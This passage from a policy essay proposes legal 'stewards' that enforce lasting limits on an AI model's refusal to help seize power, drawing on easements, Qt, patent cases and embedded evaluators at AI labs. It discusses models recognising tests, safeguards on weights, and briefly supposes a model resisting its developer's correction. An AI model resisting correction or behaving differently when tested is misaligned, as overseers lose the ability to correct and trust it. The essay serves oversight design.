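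About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing, so they did not have to rely on the buyer's promises. A steward cannot do the same, because it cannot move a safeguard's protection from a model to somewhere else.

Walsh sided with the states on one point. He rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive privacy policy let it ignore state limits on selling the data. He held that bankruptcy sales generally have to obey state laws that restrict transfers, because otherwise a bankrupt company could ignore the laws on selling firearms or human organs. A state law that let developers sell restricted models only to buyers who accepted the restriction might therefore hold in a bankruptcy sale. But it would need to cover changes of control as well as transfers of the weights, or a buyer could use the same two steps as TTAM.

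### Five legal forms compared

The steward's promise could take several legal forms. This table assumes that the steward obtained its right, and registered it where possible, before any lender had a claim on the model.

| Form of the steward's right | Share sale or merger | Sale of the model alone | Foreclosure by a lender | Bankruptcy sale | Government taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare contract | Still binds the company | Binds only a buyer who signs | Does not bind the new owner | Leaves a claim for money | Probably earns no payment |
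| Licence condition | Binds users, but the owner can waive it | New owner can waive it | New owner can waive it | New owner can waive it | Government can use the model and pay the owner |
| Registered security interest | Stays on the model | Usually stays on the model | Ranks ahead of the lender | Becomes a claim on the price | Becomes a claim on the payment |
| Title held by the steward | Steward still owns the model | Developer can sell only its licence | Lender can reach only the licence | Developer's creditors can reach only the licence | Steward receives the payment |
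| Interest created by statute | Stays on the model | Binds the buyer | Binds the new owner | Survives if money cannot replace it | Steward can claim payment |

A licence condition is less effective here than it is for copyleft software, because it does not restrict the copyright owner. Someone who buys the copyright along with the model can retrain the model and release the new version on any terms.

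The strongest arrangement that needs no new law is for the steward to hold full title to Original and license it back to the developer. The developer could then sell only its licence, and often could not transfer even that without the steward's consent. But the developer would be giving away what may be its most valuable asset, and investors would probably object.

The developer gives up less under co-ownership, but the steward gets much less protection. Under US copyright law, each co-owner can generally use and change the work without the other's permission, so the steward would still need a contract to protect its right to refuse changes or uses. In some circumstances, a bankruptcy court can also sell a jointly owned asset as a whole and give the other owner its share of the price.

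A statute could give the steward a strong right without transferring the model, by making the right bind all later owners and barring anyone from forcing the steward to accept money in its place. The right might still not survive every bankruptcy. The court in the 23andMe ruling noted that a federal appeals court had let a reorganisation plan override limits on transferring shares in a farm cooperative, relying on a part of the Bankruptcy Code that covers plans and not ordinary sales. Congress could remove the doubt by amending the Code.

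### Qt, a restriction that has outlasted several owners

The nearest working precedent concerns Qt, a set of tools for building windows, menus and other parts of computer programs. KDE, a project that makes a free desktop for Linux, depends on it. In 1998 KDE's association and Qt's Norwegian developer, Trolltech, set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation to keep Qt available as free software. The Foundation's rights have lasted as Qt passed to Nokia, then to Digia in 2012, and then to a company Digia created, now called Qt Group.

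The KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015) gives the Foundation a permanent, irrevocable licence to publish Qt under the BSD licence, which would let anyone use the code in their own products, including closed ones. The Foundation may use this right only in one of four situations:

- Twelve months have passed since the last important release of Qt's free edition.
- Twelve months have passed since the company released a version of Qt without a matching free edition.
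- Twelve months have passed since the company published unfinished code without making the source available under the agreed free licences.
- The Foundation's board decides unanimously to use the right.

The Foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and the company can prevent publication by fixing the problem in that time. An owner that stopped making free releases would therefore have at least 15 months after the last important one before publication.

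The threat works because Qt's owner sells commercial licences to companies that do not want to follow the free licence's terms. If the Foundation published the code under the BSD licence, those companies could use it without paying. An owner that broke the agreement would therefore lose much of what it had paid for.

The agreement also bars the company from transferring the copyrights in a way that would stop it from meeting its obligations, unless the buyer signs first. Before Nokia sold Qt, KDE (2012) publicly insisted that the duty would pass to any buyer, and Digia signed a letter of commitment when it bought the software. Nokia and Digia remain responsible for certain obligations that later owners cannot fulfil, which gives a seller some reason to choose its buyer carefully.

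A new owner cannot easily vote the restriction away. The company and KDE each appoint two board members, and KDE's members decide ties. The company can change the required licences only if three-quarters of the board approves, so at least one KDE representative must agree. But the company can terminate the agreement if KDE closes, stops using Qt or goes two years without a free release of its main software. An easement normally continues even if its holder becomes inactive.

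KDE says that the agreements remain valid in a buy-out, merger or bankruptcy. Qt's past sales support the claim about buy-outs, but no owner of Qt has gone bankrupt while holding it. The design should help if one does, because the company has already granted the licence and insolvency is not among the triggers. Norwegian law governs the agreement, so an American case might not be a reliable guide.

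An AI steward could not simply copy this arrangement, because publishing Original's weights would let anyone train the refusal away, while publishing Qt serves the Foundation's purpose. The steward would need a different dormant right, such as an exclusive licence that ends the owner's use of the model if the owner removes the refusal. That would also threaten the owner with a large loss, but without making the weights public.

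### Patent promises that bind later owners

Patents offer a simpler precedent, because some promises about a patent bind a later buyer who neither signed them nor knew of them. In 1982 Philips agreed not to enforce certain audio and video patents against Panasonic. One of those patents, on processing television pictures, passed through two more companies before Innovus Prime bought it in 2011 and sued Panasonic.

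In 2013, Judge Ronald Whyte of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Panasonic in *Innovus Prime, LLC v. Panasonic Corporation*. Philips had given up the right to sue Panasonic over a patent it once owned, so neither Philips nor any later owner could sell that right. A patent buyer therefore bears the risk of missing an earlier licence. The judge acknowledged that this could be unfair to a buyer who had no notice, but considered the rule well settled.

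The decision also addressed a worry among free software authors. Property, intangible's *Does a Covenant Not to Sue Run With the Patent?* (2013) explains that one draft of the third GPL used a promise not to sue over patents, but the drafters went back to a licence because they feared that a promise would not bind a later owner of the patents. Whyte saw no real difference between an unconditional promise not to sue and a licence.

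According to Law360 (2020), the rule makes only the permission to use the patent binding on later owners, not the rest of the licence agreement. Duties about payments, confidentiality and settling disputes may stay with the original parties. The developer's promise to preserve a refusal is also a duty, so it would not pass to a buyer under this rule. Panasonic only needed the court not to interfere with it, whereas the steward needs the new owner to refrain from changing a model it now owns.

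#### The $1,000 pledge

A duty did bind later owners in a case about Ethernet, the standard for connecting computers in a local network. In 1994 National Semiconductor wanted the engineers who set the standard to adopt its method for letting old and new equipment work together, so it promised to license the technology to anyone for a single payment of $1,000. The engineers adopted the method.

National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks in 1998 and gave it a copy of the promise. In 2002 Vertical announced new terms and began demanding far more. It later passed the patents to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), a company owned by Vertical's former patent counsel. N-Data also knew about the promise, but refused to license the technology for $1,000.

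The FTC accused N-Data of unfair competition and unfair business practices, and N-Data settled without admitting to breaking the law. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008) describes an order that required N-Data to offer the $1,000 licence before it could enforce the patents. If a company ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but had to offer a $35,000 licence when it sued. N-Data could transfer the patents only to a single buyer that agreed to be bound by the order, which would last 20 years.

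The result came from a regulator's power over unfair conduct, and the commissioners approved the settlement by only three votes to two (FTC, 2008). The majority stressed that breaking an earlier owner's promise would not usually be enough. In this case, the whole industry had relied on the promise when it chose the technology, and companies could no longer switch to another without great expense.

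A safeguard promise would fit this reasoning best if other companies had relied on it, for example by building Original into products they could not easily move to another model. Even then, the FTC would have to choose to bring the case, and the steward could not force it to.

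## What would an outside steward need in order to enforce one?

A steward that cannot count on the FTC needs its own right to sue and the means to use it. Suppose a statute or a carefully drafted contract lets the steward stop anyone from training away Original's refusal to help with illegitimate seizures of power. The steward would then have much the same job as the trust that accepted the farmer's easement. It would have to detect changes to the model and get to court before they do harm.

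In *Cultivating Open Information Platforms* (2002), Molly Van Houweling proposed that nonprofits modeled on land trusts could keep shared information resources open for other people to build on. Her proposal only partly fits an AI steward. Outsiders can usually tell whether a resource is still open by trying to use it. An AI steward would enforce a limit on a model that its owner may keep secret, so the steward would need access to the company itself.

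### A baseline for a model

A land trust starts with a signed report on the condition of the land. The developer could quickly produce part of an equivalent report for Original by calculating a digital fingerprint of its weights and giving that to the steward. The steward would not need a copy of the weights, so nobody could steal the model from the steward.

The fingerprint shows that a file has changed but not whether the refusal has survived. For that, the steward needs a record of how the model behaves. Suppose it writes 2,000 requests for help with coups and election-rigging, and Original refuses 1,990 of them (99.5%). A later version refuses 1,960 (98%). The steward can check whether luck could explain the fall by dividing the difference by its standard error:

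0.015 ÷ √((0.995 × 0.005 + 0.98 × 0.02) ÷ 2,000) ≈ 4.3

A result above about 2 is unlikely to be luck, so the steward has good evidence that the refusal is weaker. With only 100 requests, the same fall would give a result of about 1, which is weak evidence. The steward would also have to keep some requests secret, because a developer that has seen them all could train the model to refuse only those.

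Test results can still mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing group Apollo Research, lists this evaluation awareness among the reasons why outsiders should examine more than the finished model. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. The baseline should therefore also describe the developer's filters and monitoring, and include samples of the model's behaviour in ordinary work.

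Fingerprints and test sets already exist, but testers have no common method that a court could treat as standard. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. In the Salvatore case, the land trust lost the argument over replanting partly because nobody could show what had grown there before. A steward with a poor baseline could lose for the same reason.

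### What outside evaluators can see and publish now

Some AI companies already let outsiders inspect their work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance and decides what falls into them.

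This power to redact can remove a great deal of evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and its agreement let it tell readers when redactions mattered. Redactions had been much less of a problem in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

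OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on September 12. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and may talk to the researchers responsible. But each agreement is narrower than this list suggests.

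- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its publication terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
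- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December with a handful of models. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
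- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will also publish some findings.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated Apollo's task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI replied to critics that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

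A steward could not work under all of these terms. Someone who planned to use Original to seize power would have little reason to release the retrained version, so a ban on publishing results about internal models would hide the breach that matters most. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. But the steward most needs to hear from the engineer whom a manager has told to remove the refusal, and that engineer should be able to call without the company knowing.

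### A right to inspect is not a right to forbid

Suppose METR's staff learned, while working at a developer, that the developer's directors planned to train away a refusal. They could object, and they could publish a report after the company had made its redactions. They could not ask a court to stop the training, because the published agreements give evaluators access and a right to publish but no say over what the company does with its models. The holder of a conservation easement does get a say over what the owner does with the property. William Whyte, the journalist who popularised these easements, described the purchase as a way to "buy away from the owner his right to louse [the property] up" (quoted in Van Houweling).

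Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. But a bank takes its examiners seriously because their regulator can order it to stop an unsafe practice, and METR has no regulator behind it.

Publicity has some force. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report. A company may well correct a document to avoid embarrassment, but it is less likely to give up a profitable or politically useful change to its model for the same reason.

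### Notice before changes

A steward needs advance notice from the company before training starts, but companies now disclose some problems after they happen. In September, OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six reports from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). OpenAI also wants assessors to give it advance notice of problems so that it has time to fix them before the assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

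The difficulty is deciding which changes require notice. A farmer builds a barn once in a generation, but a developer may adjust its models every week, and a steward that had to approve every adjustment would soon delay the company's work or stop reading the notices. The agreement could let routine training go ahead if the new version passes the steward's tests before anyone uses it. The developer would have to give 30 days' notice only of a transfer of the weights, a change of control, or training that targets the refusal. If the steward misses the deadline, its silence should count as a denial. The Colorado deed that treated silence as approval of a footpath would be a poor precedent here.

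### A court order in time

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, and in urgent cases can do it without first hearing the other side. An order issued without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. The steward would then have to win a preliminary injunction, as the Peconic Land Trust did over the 5.9 acres on Long Island.

To get either order, the steward needs evidence that it can show a judge immediately. The developer should have to keep logs of all training on Original and open them to the steward on request. The judge would probably also ask the steward for security, which is money to cover the developer's losses if the order was wrong. If the developer says that each day of delay costs it $2 million, the security for 14 days could be $28 million. The parties could set a lower figure in the agreement, and could also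 state there that money cannot repair a breach. Some courts give weight to such clauses, but judges do not have to follow them.

### Money

A steward would cost far more to run than a land trust. If it employed three specialists at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, and spent another $300,000 a year on computing, it would need $1.2 million a year. At the 4% spending rate used for the farm, that requires an endowment of $30 million. A legal reserve of $10 million would bring the total to $40 million, compared with $25,000 to monitor the farm.

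Evaluators currently protect their independence by refusing fees. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free in its work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Both therefore need other funders. A developer that wants a restriction to last could instead give the steward the whole $40 million, nonrefundable, when it grants the restriction, so that new managers would have no yearly payment to withhold. The agreement should also include a fee clause like the one in the Salvatore easement.

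Insurance would help less than it does with land. Terrafirma's members have mostly small, unrelated disputes, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced models, and one lawsuit could use up a whole fund. Public money is another possibility. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

### A backup steward and a public official

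Each of OpenAI's four assessors has its own task, and nothing published gives one the right to take over from another. A steward's agreement should name a backup that has already accepted the role. The backup would hold a sealed copy of the baseline and the unused test requests. If the steward closes, stops filing its yearly report or loses its independence, the backup should take over the restriction and receive the endowment.

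A developer might try to buy its steward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A developer that bought its steward would control both the model and the right to restrict it, much as a land trust does when it inherits a farm on which it holds an easement. One reason to require that the steward be a charity is that a charity has no shares to sell, though a developer could still hire its staff.

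For land, the state attorney general is the last line of defence. If the steward is a charity, the attorney general can probably already act against directors who misuse its funds, but would need clear authority to sue the developer to protect the refusal. The company's own committees are no substitute for a public authority. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings, but that independent oversight committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An attorney general would also need technical staff or a budget to hire experts. In Wyoming, much of that work was done by a willing newspaper owner who could read the deed in the public records, but a private citizen could not examine the training logs.

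### What an enabling statute would have to settle

A legislature could borrow the structure of the Uniform Conservation Easement Act, though almost every part would need new content.

An easement attaches to a piece of land, so a statute for AI would have to define what the steward's interest attaches to. A workable choice is the registered model and any model made by changing or combining its weights, with a separate duty on the developer for advanced models it trains later. The Act also allows "affirmative obligations", and a statute for AI should too, because the steward needs the developer to keep logs and run tests as well as refrain from harmful training.

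The list of permitted purposes should be short. It could include preventing a model from helping with illegitimate seizures of power or with weapons capable of mass killing, and keeping the model under human control. It should exclude commercial aims, such as keeping customers away from a competitor. Federal tax law requires an open-space easement to yield "a significant public benefit" before the donor can take a deduction. A similar test would help to exclude restrictions whose only value is publicity.

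As with land, only charities and public bodies should be able to hold the interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, and the statute could apply this rule to the steward's directors and senior staff. It could also require them to wait two years before taking a job with the developer. Since the steward would learn valuable secrets, a public body should check its security before the steward accepts its first restriction. The Act does not require this of land trusts because their files contain little worth stealing.

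A public registry would list each restricted model's fingerprint, owner, steward and the terms of its restriction. The weights and test requests would stay secret. The owner would have to register each new version. Buyers and lenders would search by both fingerprint and company name. As under the Act, the restriction should not take priority over an earlier lender's claim unless that lender has agreed to it.

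A perpetual restriction makes little sense for a model that may be obsolete within a few years. The restriction on Original could instead last as long as anyone keeps or uses a covered version. The duty concerning later models could run for a fixed term, perhaps ten years, which only the steward could extend, and only once.

The owner, the steward, the backup and the attorney general should all be able to sue. Letting any member of the public sue would have helped Robert Hicks in Wyoming, but here it would also let competitors demand to see the developer's training records. A better way to use outside information would be to protect employees who report breaches and require the attorney general to answer the steward's complaints within a set time.

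The Act leaves courts' powers to general law, which has caused decades of argument about cy pres. A new statute could avoid this by letting the developer and the steward agree on changes that strengthen the safeguard or leave it equally strong, while requiring a court's approval for any change that weakens it. The attorney general would take part in the court case, and the judge could appoint an expert to oppose the change, which would prevent a repeat of the unopposed request in Otero County.

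### Objections

#### A badly written limit could block safety fixes

Suppose researchers discover that users can get past Original's refusal by presenting a coup as a scene in a novel. Fixing this requires more training, which a restriction against any change to the refusal would forbid. Worse, the refusal itself might turn out to be harmful, for example if Original started to treat its own developer as a usurper and resist correction.

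The best reply is to restrict only the result. The developer could train the model however it liked, as long as the new version still passed the steward's tests. In an emergency, it could act first and give notice within 24 hours. It should always be free to switch the model off, since nobody can seize power with a model that is not running. These terms deal well with the novel but less well with a harmful refusal, because the repaired model might fail the old tests. The developer would then have to keep Original offline until the steward agreed to new tests or a court ordered them.

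#### The steward could come under the developer's influence

In a passage Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. The field is small, so a steward would recruit from the same circle. Developers also want some control over who comes in. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

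A ban on all social ties would leave the steward with few people who understood the models. The steward could instead limit the harm from those ties by publishing a yearly list of every notice it received and every change it approved, with its reasons, delaying publication of anything genuinely secret. Different bodies could appoint its directors, so that no single company or donor chose a majority. The backup steward could review a sample of the approvals. These measures wouldn't guarantee independence, but the developer would have to influence several organisations to control the steward, and much of the evidence would be public.

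#### The steward could become too powerful

A steward that can block changes to a leading model might demand money or political favours for its consent, or delay one developer to help another. If a single steward held restrictions over every major model, whoever controlled it would have great influence over the industry.

The steward should have as little power as the job allows. A land trust cannot farm the land it protects, and a steward should likewise have no right to run Original, decide what it is for or add new restrictions later. If the steward refuses consent for a reason outside the listed purposes, the developer should be able to get a quick ruling and recover its costs. The statute could also limit how many of the largest developers any one steward may cover. This would raise costs, because each steward would need its own specialists.

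#### A copy takes minutes and a lawsuit takes months

A one-terabyte file of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, so even an order issued the same day could come too late to prevent a copy.

A steward therefore needs protection that works before anyone reaches a court. The developer could encrypt the stored weights so that unlocking them takes any two of three keys, held by the developer, the steward and the backup. The steward and the backup could not take the model for themselves, because they would not have the file. But a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and an insider could copy them then. Closing this gap would take something like the tamper-resistant chips that Petrie and colleagues proposed, set to reject training jobs the steward has not approved. Without such chips, a lawsuit is useful mainly against an owner that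 wants to keep operating openly, because its staff, customers and assets are within the court's reach.

#### Someone seizing power may ignore the court

A government or owner that is ready to overthrow the constitutional order will not obey an injunction about model training, and no private restriction can solve this problem. Land trusts offer no precedent for it because they have never had to enforce an easement against an army.

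But most attempts to seize power depend on other people's cooperation, and many of those people will still care about the law. A court order would give engineers a lawful reason to refuse to retrain the model, and cloud companies a reason to stop providing computing power. It would also warn the public, which would be most useful early on, when the plotters want to remove the model's refusal but still need to appear law-abiding.

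A government acting in secret would be much harder to stop. It could classify the retraining and threaten the steward's staff with prosecution if they revealed it. A backup steward in another country might speak more freely, but only if it already knew what was happening. The same government could forbid the developer from sharing anything with it.
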